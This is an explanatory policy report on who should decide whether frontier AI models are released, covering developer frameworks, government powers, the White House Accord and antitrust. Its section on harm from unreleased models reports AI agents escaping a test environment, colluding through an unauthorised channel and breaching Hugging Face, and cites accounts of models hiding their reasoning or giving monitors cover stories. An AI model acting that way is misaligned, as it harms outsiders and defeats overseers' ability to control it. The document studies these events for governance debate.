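# Who should decide whether a powerful AI system is released: developers, governments or an international body

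## What does it mean to release an AI system, and what powers does a decider need?

Releasing an AI system means making it available to people outside the organisation that trained it, its developer. Releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, can bring large benefits and large harms. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for a criminal. Suppose a developer has just finished such a model, and its tests point to great benefits and some serious dangers, but nobody is very sure how large either is. Someone then has to decide whether to release it, withhold it, or release it to only some people at first.

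At the end of 2026, the developer usually decides whether a powerful AI system is released. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly judge for themselves when a model is ready. Governments have begun to make part of the decision, most visibly in the United States, and more than twenty national leaders have asked for an international institution. The debate over who should decide is often hard to follow because people use "release" for several different acts and "decide" for several different powers.

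### Forms of release, and what a decider can undo

The idea that release comes in degrees goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman examined systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model through a page or app that the developer runs), cloud-based (users' own programs send it requests through an application programming interface, or API), downloadable, and fully open. More openness spreads power and lets outsiders audit the system, but it also makes harm harder to control.

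Staged release is a slightly odd fit for that list because it is more a schedule than a kind of access. A developer gradually widens the group of users and makes a new decision before each step. In 2019 OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model. Solaiman recounts that the company published four versions of increasing size over nine months and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners.

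Ordering the forms of release slightly differently, by how much the decider can reverse afterwards, helps with a yes-or-no decision.

Internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, comes before any release. The developer can switch the model off at any moment without cutting off outside customers, but the model's work remains, including code it has written and any successor it has helped to train. Anthropic now treats one such use as a separate decision. It said on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Internal use can also harm outsiders in ways that switching off the model does not undo. According to the same report, models had breached other companies during testing.

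The next option is to release the system to chosen partners. In April 2026, as Mondaq's *License To Model* describes, Anthropic gave a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government access to its Mythos model under a programme named Project Glasswing. The developer knows who each partner is and can cancel anyone's access. Cancelling stops further use, but a partner who has learnt of an unpatched flaw still knows about it. Outsiders may also gain some access because, as Solaiman points out, a developer cannot fully monitor whether people share their screens or passwords. Partners who hold downloaded copies can pass them on.

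A paid interface may have millions of users, but each has an account, and the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can log requests, limit their rate and filter the answers. It can also take back part of a release without ending it, for example by banning one customer or tightening a safeguard overnight.

A decider has to approve a model together with a particular set of safeguards, because the same model can be released with different ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use and Mythos has some of them lifted, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* explains. Removing a safeguard after approval is therefore arguably a new release. Even approved safeguards may fail. Anthropic has warned that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks,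 inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, according to Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*.

General access opens the system to anyone, sometimes free and with little check on who is asking. Technically, a developer can recall it as easily as a paid service, because the developer still hosts the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and gave it 90 minutes to comply, by Mondaq's account. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, Americans included, and the government lifted the curbs less than three weeks later. A recall can therefore work quickly, but it can also cut off more people than intended. It hurts more people as more of them build on the model, and Mondaq warns that companies abroad could lose tools they depend on to operate. This may make a decider hesitate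 to order a recall at all.

The last form is open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer. Once the developer publishes them, it can't undo the release by deleting the original file, because the copies remain. Users can also weaken or remove the safety controls, and nobody can easily track what they do. Solaiman notes, however, that ordinary consumer hardware will not run the largest models. This barrier probably stops a hobbyist but is unlikely to stop a company or a state.

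A model's weights can also become public by accident. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. Anyone who approves a reversible form of release therefore accepts some chance, perhaps small, that the weights will leak and make it irreversible.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide openness more finely, into compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything). These components also differ in whether their release can be reversed. The owner of a computing cluster can withdraw access to it later, but nobody can recall a dataset or a set of weights that other people have already downloaded.

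### Five powers

People who want a government or an agency to "oversee" releases may mean any of five powers: to test, to advise, to veto, to authorise or to recall. A body can have one of these powers without the others.

The power to test is the ability to get access to a model and examine it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models but cannot compel developers to hand them over. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute also has no authority to hold a model back if it finds something alarming in testing.

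To advise is to report findings or make recommendations that somebody else may follow or ignore. Auditors advise in this sense, though people easily mistake an audit for an approval. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits of frontier developers from 2028, as the lawyer Tam notes in a survey of the new American rules. These auditors will report on whether a company has kept to its legal duties and procedures. They will not approve releases, so a company could pass its audit and release a dangerous model a month later.

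A veto stops a release that would otherwise go ahead. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists this among many other proposals. A government with only that power would block a few models, and developers would decide on the rest. The government would still need some way to learn that a dangerous release was coming, so a veto without any power to test models is not very useful.

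Authorisation is a decision that law or a binding agreement requires before a release may go ahead. The power to authorise a release does not always come with the power to recall it. For example, a developer that publishes open weights in a country with no licensing law is the only party that authorises the release, but publishing them gives up any chance of reversing it.

An authoriser may also decide who can use a model instead of whether it can be released. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the US government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both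 statements can be true if the government only requested this arrangement and OpenAI chose not to refuse. The government would then be authorising access in practice, but without the legal basis that the definition requires.

Recall is the authority to withdraw or restrict a system after release. The June order against Fable 5 is the clearest case so far of a government using this power alone. The Decoder reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of the planned release. They had neither authorised nor vetoed the model, but they restricted it within days.

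How many of the five powers a decider needs depends on how the system is released. For a hosted model, the powers to test and recall might be enough if the decider watches closely and the harm builds up slowly, but a fast cyberattack could be over before anyone recalled the model. Recall is useless for open weights once someone has downloaded them, so the decider needs a veto or the power to authorise release, and needs test results early enough to use that power.

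### What happens when nobody decides

A veto and a power to authorise are more or less equivalent when the decider is prompt and united, but they differ when it is late or divided. Under an objection rule, a release may go ahead unless the decider objects, whereas under an approval rule it must wait until the decider approves.

If a reviewer has 30 days to examine a model but turns out to need 90, the developer may release it on day 31 under an objection rule, with only a third of the examination done. Under an approval rule, the developer must wait until the reviewer finishes on day 90, and can never release the model if the reviewer never finishes.

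When a board can't agree on whether to release a model, the outcome depends on the default rule. If a board of six needs four votes to act and splits three to three, the model is released if the rules require a vote to block it, but withheld if they require a vote to approve it.

An objection rule therefore tends to let through harmful models that nobody had time to understand, and a developer may gain by submitting a very long file very late. Under an approval rule, opponents need only stall to block a release, and useful models tend to wait because nobody has had time to clear them. Delay costs money and also harms safety. TechCentral reported that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners, the company complained that such a process would keep the tools from cybersecurity professionals, among others.

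Legislators can combine the two rules in one bill. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would oblige developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for the evaluation, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy, so the bill would require approval for up to 60 days and then treat silence as consent.

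A 2025 Senate bill, whose text appears on congress.wiki, seems stricter. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce before complying with the bill's duties to the government, which include handing over detailed information about the system's training and architecture. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and no deadline would lift the ban. But the provision makes deployment depend on the developer's compliance, not on an official's judgement that the model is safe.

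Whether a release should go ahead unless the decider objects, or wait until the decider approves, probably depends on the form of release. If the developer can switch the model off, a mistaken release lasts only until somebody notices the damage and acts, so an objection rule is easier to defend. If the weights are open, a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken refusal causes delay. This is the best argument for requiring approval before open-weight release, even if earlier steps don't require it.

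The current default in the United States is unclear. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) provides for voluntary review and disclaims mandatory licensing. But the government has not published the detailed framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

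### Who holds the five powers in December 2026

The entries for the European Commission are based on the EU's AI Act of 2024. Those for China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, are based on its 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public.

| | Test | Advise | Veto | Authorise | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own models | Internal safety teams | By withholding a model | Yes, in most countries | Hosted models only |
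| US government | By voluntary agreement | Yes | By request or export control | In practice, without a licensing law | Hosted models, by export control |
| European Commission | Yes, with power to demand access | Guidelines and codes | None before release | No | Within the EU market |
| China's regulator | Security assessments | Yes | Public services | Public services | Public services |
| UK AI Security Institute | With the developer's consent | Yes | No | No | No |
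| United Nations | No | Through a scientific panel | No | No | No |

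## How do developers decide today?

Each leading developer has written its own policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. These policies work in similar ways. The developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It tests new models for them and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability. The developer also judges whether those safeguards are good enough, so the release decision depends heavily on who inside the company makes that judgement and whether anyone can overturn it.

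### A release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to deploy the model.

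At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, considers a new model's test results and recommends safeguards. If testers found that the model could break into well-defended computer networks, the group might recommend that only vetted security firms get the full version. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to authorise the release.

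OpenAI's board of directors can still step in. In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris that the committee oversees major model releases. The company said in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. This is a real power, but a release goes ahead unless the directors object, and they depend on information from the managers they are supposed to check.

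OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The main roles seem to have survived so far, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still gives roles to the advisory group and the board committee. It also describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life, from research to internal and then external deployment.

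Some of these practices now overlap with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that current law doesn't require and that OpenAI can change whenever it likes.

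### A release at Anthropic

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's plans for its own models can fall well short of what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would now need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. Its industry-wide recommendation is that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that it will not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security good enough to stop most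 hacking operations by the leading cyber powers. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its rivals don't.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes with some redactions. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might be misused, which safeguards are in place and whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. A report covers all deployed models together, with updates on individual models between reports, so it is closer to a regular disclosure than to an approval of a particular release.

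Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in version 3 as similar. The chief executive, who runs the business that sells the model, therefore also helps decide whether it is safe.

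The Trust is supposed to balance this. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, released in April 2026, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. These powers help the trustees get information, but none is a veto. Trustees who opposed a launch would have to work through the directors they had chosen, and the launch might well happen first. Employees are another possible check. Since February 2026 they have had more ways to report breaches of the policy, and they can ask informally whether something counts as one.

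Three other developers also keep the decision inside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, requires a "safety case", a written argument that the risks are acceptable. A governance body inside Google must find it adequate before general release. Meta's framework of February 2025 left the choice to senior decision-makers after an internal review. xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in setting numerical limits, such as a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. An outsider can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized", but xAI chose both the test and the pass mark.

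### Four release decisions

Developers have held back models, or parts of them, several times. The first well-known case was the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's leaders feared, mostly because the model wrote so fluently, that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. They released the largest version only in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Only OpenAI's board could have overruled them, since no regulator had any say over language models. OpenAI released the weights of each version openly, so it could look for harm between releases but couldn't recall a version once it was out. It also didn't fully control the timing, because two graduate students published their own replica of the full-size model in August, before OpenAI released the original.

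Anthropic went further in April 2026 and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because its own tests had shown that the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model first to the partners in Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's management made this decision, and its board could have reversed it. The company didn't need a rule requiring it to withhold the model. That same month, it added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy didn't require it. The US government could have restricted the model further through export controls, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but it had no obvious legal way to make Anthropic release it.

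The GPT-6 Astra decision was harder because OpenAI had classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity, its most dangerous category. Astra was the company's first model at that level, as *Path to Astra* explains. OpenAI announced the classification on 1 September 2026 and began the release two days later. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions, according to Axios. The evidence came largely from OpenAI's own evaluations, and its leadership made the decision. The board could have delayed the launch, and the US government could have asked for a delay or tried to impose one through export controls.

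Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The old and new scales are not quite comparable, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Still, within 17 months of the policy change, OpenAI had released a model with a Critical capability and could say that it had followed its own framework.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised it to do. The decision was again up to OpenAI's leadership, and the company's board could have overruled it either way. No outside body is known to have ordered the company to stop. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, which is probably the best single piece of evidence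 for trusting developers.

But this evidence suffers from selection bias. Outsiders learn that a company has held back a model when the company announces it or a newspaper finds out. If someone inside the company argues for a delay and loses, the launch looks like any other. The four known cases of caution therefore show that developers sometimes restrain themselves, but not how often they fail to.

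### The case for leaving it to developers

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff have trained the model and watched it work for months, whereas an outside evaluator may get a few weeks with it and no access to its design. Much of the evidence also calls for judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer's staff are arguably the most likely to judge correctly.

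Developers can also act faster than regulators. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, delayed the full internal deployment of another and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that no safety incident had prompted the decision. A regulator would have needed legal grounds to order such a pause, and might have struggled to find any without an incident.

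Developers also have a reason to be careful, because a company that releases a dangerous model can expect lawsuits, angry customers and resignations. But this incentive is limited, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and a large enough attack using its model could do far more damage than that to other people.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest version of this case. He argues that the risk of AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and is not fixed like the odds on a die. A careful developer at the frontier can then lead others to follow its example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.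 The same essay also proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, so Amodei is not arguing that developers should be left alone.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will be enough for later ones. If even the best company's standards are too low, persuading other companies to copy them won't make the technology safe. A company that races to stay ahead so that it can set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

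### Money, rivals and rules that the developer can rewrite

A developer that holds back a model loses sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. This conflict has sharpened at Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the week before it announced the delays, the shares fell below their initial price of $83. On the day of the announcement they were up about 8%, so investors don't seem to have punished the company for its caution, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

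The effect of competition is clearer in the difference between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. He thinks developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, has settled for 14 days, though Amodei says the wait may get longer.

Critics and defenders of Anthropic disagree about its record. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin cited, among other things, Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial but suspects that other considerations forced several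 of these decisions. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company held a model back on principle or because it had little choice.

A developer can also change its promises whenever it wants. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as the new powers for the Trust, and others loosened it. On 14 May 2025, about a week before putting its higher security standard into force, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, but few regulated companies can amend a rule days before it applies to them.

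The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it couldn't. Anthropic argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If careful companies stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic gave up a firm promise because of a situation that it expected but conceded "has not yet arisen".

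OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. Under its April 2025 framework, it would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune reported, and safety experts were divided over the policy. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

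Both policies make the level of safety depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone, although its conditions limit how far. Anthropic's version avoids a race to the bottom only if someone can verify that the others are following the recommendations, which no developer can do alone.

Anthropic currently decides on its own releases, but it acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

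### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They started from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord therefore leaves release decisions with each company and is meant to improve how the company makes them.

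The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
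3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

By the time of the demand about hacking, Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models got into outsiders' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

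Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

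The first deadlines came out of a 3 December meeting between the signatories and the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies have also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance by the same date.

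The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, which is slightly awkward. The companies' audits may also be quite different. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

Even a perfect audit under the accord would not amount to approval of a release, and neither would the audits that Illinois will require. Suppose a company's control is to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and give the results to the chief executive. The auditor confirms that the company ran the tests properly and that the chief executive received the results. If the results show that the model is dangerous and the chief executive releases it anyway, the company could still pass, because the control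 worked as designed.

The board committee is the closest thing to an approving body. A determined committee could treat a dangerous model as a problem the company has to fix before launch. But the accord doesn't require the committee to approve a release, and the committee's members are directors of the company that wants to sell the model.

Opinion on the accord was divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that it balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead, because the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

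### Outside evaluators and agreements between rivals

Anthropic has gone further than the accord in the access it allows outsiders. In October 2026 it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

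Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and most will get less access than METR, which is in the highest tier. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

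These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about a risk. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to one person who knew about them. But the developers still choose their evaluators, and an organisation that hopes to be invited to evaluate the next model has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

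METR has been frank about Anthropic so far. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, a worrying sign about how much time remained to set rules. As thezvi noted in October, it had also questioned the methods behind one of the company's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low. Embedded evaluators can thus make it harder for a developer to mislead the public or itself, but they have no power to stop a release. Anthropic also entered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

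If holding back a model alone would put a developer at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is for several to hold back together. In December, the accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian press report on the meeting. The reported commitments don't give the Forum the power to hold back a member's model.

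American antitrust law limits how much further AI developers could go in coordinating their releases. Rivals can usually share safety research or write a common testing standard. An agreement not to release models above a certain capability before a certain date is much riskier legally, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output, one of the main things the law forbids.

A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association couldn't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would make a rather similar argument.

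Antitrust regulators have some reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and had used their cooperation on the problem to delay solving it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could similarly misuse a joint safety standard by setting it at a level that suits them all or that new competitors can't afford to meet.

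Informal support from the White House would not be enough to protect developers either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court found that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because government officials knew of their conduct or tacitly approved it. A joint pause that the administration had merely encouraged could therefore still end up in court, possibly under a later administration that disliked it. Developers who wanted a binding agreement to hold back a model would probably need Congress to exempt them first.

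## Is release the right moment to decide?

Most existing and proposed rules for frontier models take effect when a developer wants to release one. The American AI Security Act, for example, would have the NSA examine certain models just before release. This timing assumes that a model can do little harm while it stays inside the company that made it, an assumption that became much harder to defend in 2026.

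### Harm from unreleased models

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws when AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of the models working on separate tasks. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier and blamed a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) as much as a failure of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported.

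A rule about release would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described it as a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the model could do. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to customers since June. Even if a government had approved that product with all its safeguards, the same model would still have been dangerous in a test without some of them.

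Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several warnings before the breach and failed to act on them. In late May, one internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. An outside decider who relied on those leaders for information would have been no better informed.

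The damage seems to have been modest. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. A single incident is weak evidence of how often this will happen or how bad it could get, but it does show that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies doubt the newest models can be released safely at all. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They told her that the most advanced models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new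 models.

Two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, but readers can't tell how senior they are or what share of their colleagues agree. Worried employees are also probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company disputes the account in its quoted reply. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back even when that hurts the company.

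Anthropic's reply matters because the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would eliminate the release decision, but a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack would be just as dangerous.

### Three earlier decisions

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. The law could require someone's approval before the training starts, before the developer's staff begin to use the finished model, or before the model helps to build its successor. An earlier decision can prevent more harm, but whoever makes it has less evidence.

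Before training, there is no model to test. The developer knows how much computing power and data it will use, how its previous models behaved, and roughly how well the new one will predict text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company forecast its text prediction performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Nobody has a comparable way to forecast what a model will be able to do. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Refusing permission at this stage prevents every later harm from the model, including the theft of its weights, but it also gives up every benefit based on a guess. Some proposed treaties would still require approval before training.

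Training can also do harm before it has finished. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, many of which now involve running code on networked computers. The first unauthorised message between OpenAI's agents dates from 12 May, during a training run. Whoever decides may therefore want to review a run partway through. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests each time a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. Checks like these make it possible to approve the start of a run without yet deciding whether it should finish.

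By the time the developer wants to deploy the model internally, it can run much the same tests as it would before release. Refusing permission then could still stop the model from damaging the company's code, or an employee from misusing it. But it would be too late to prevent harm during training, and thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. The decider also needs the results of dangerous-capability tests, which can themselves cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in the middle of such a test. So approval for internal deployment isn't enough without rules for how the developer runs the tests, such as how well it isolates them from the internet.

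The last of the three decisions, whether to use the model to build its successor, could draw on weeks of experience with the model in other work. It can still prevent a flaw from passing from one generation to the next. If a model writes the training code for its successor, invents practice problems and grades the answers, its flaws may carry over. The people looking for those flaws may also be relying on the old model for help.

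It is hard to say when a model starts building its successor. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work. AI has also had meaningful input into the design of the company's latest models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If AI is already doing this much of the research, there is no obvious first day on which to ask for permission. A fixed wait, like the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted, partly avoids the problem because it begins when training ends, but somebody still has to notice if the researchers start early.

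### Pachocki's common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes limits on development that all frontier developers would share. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

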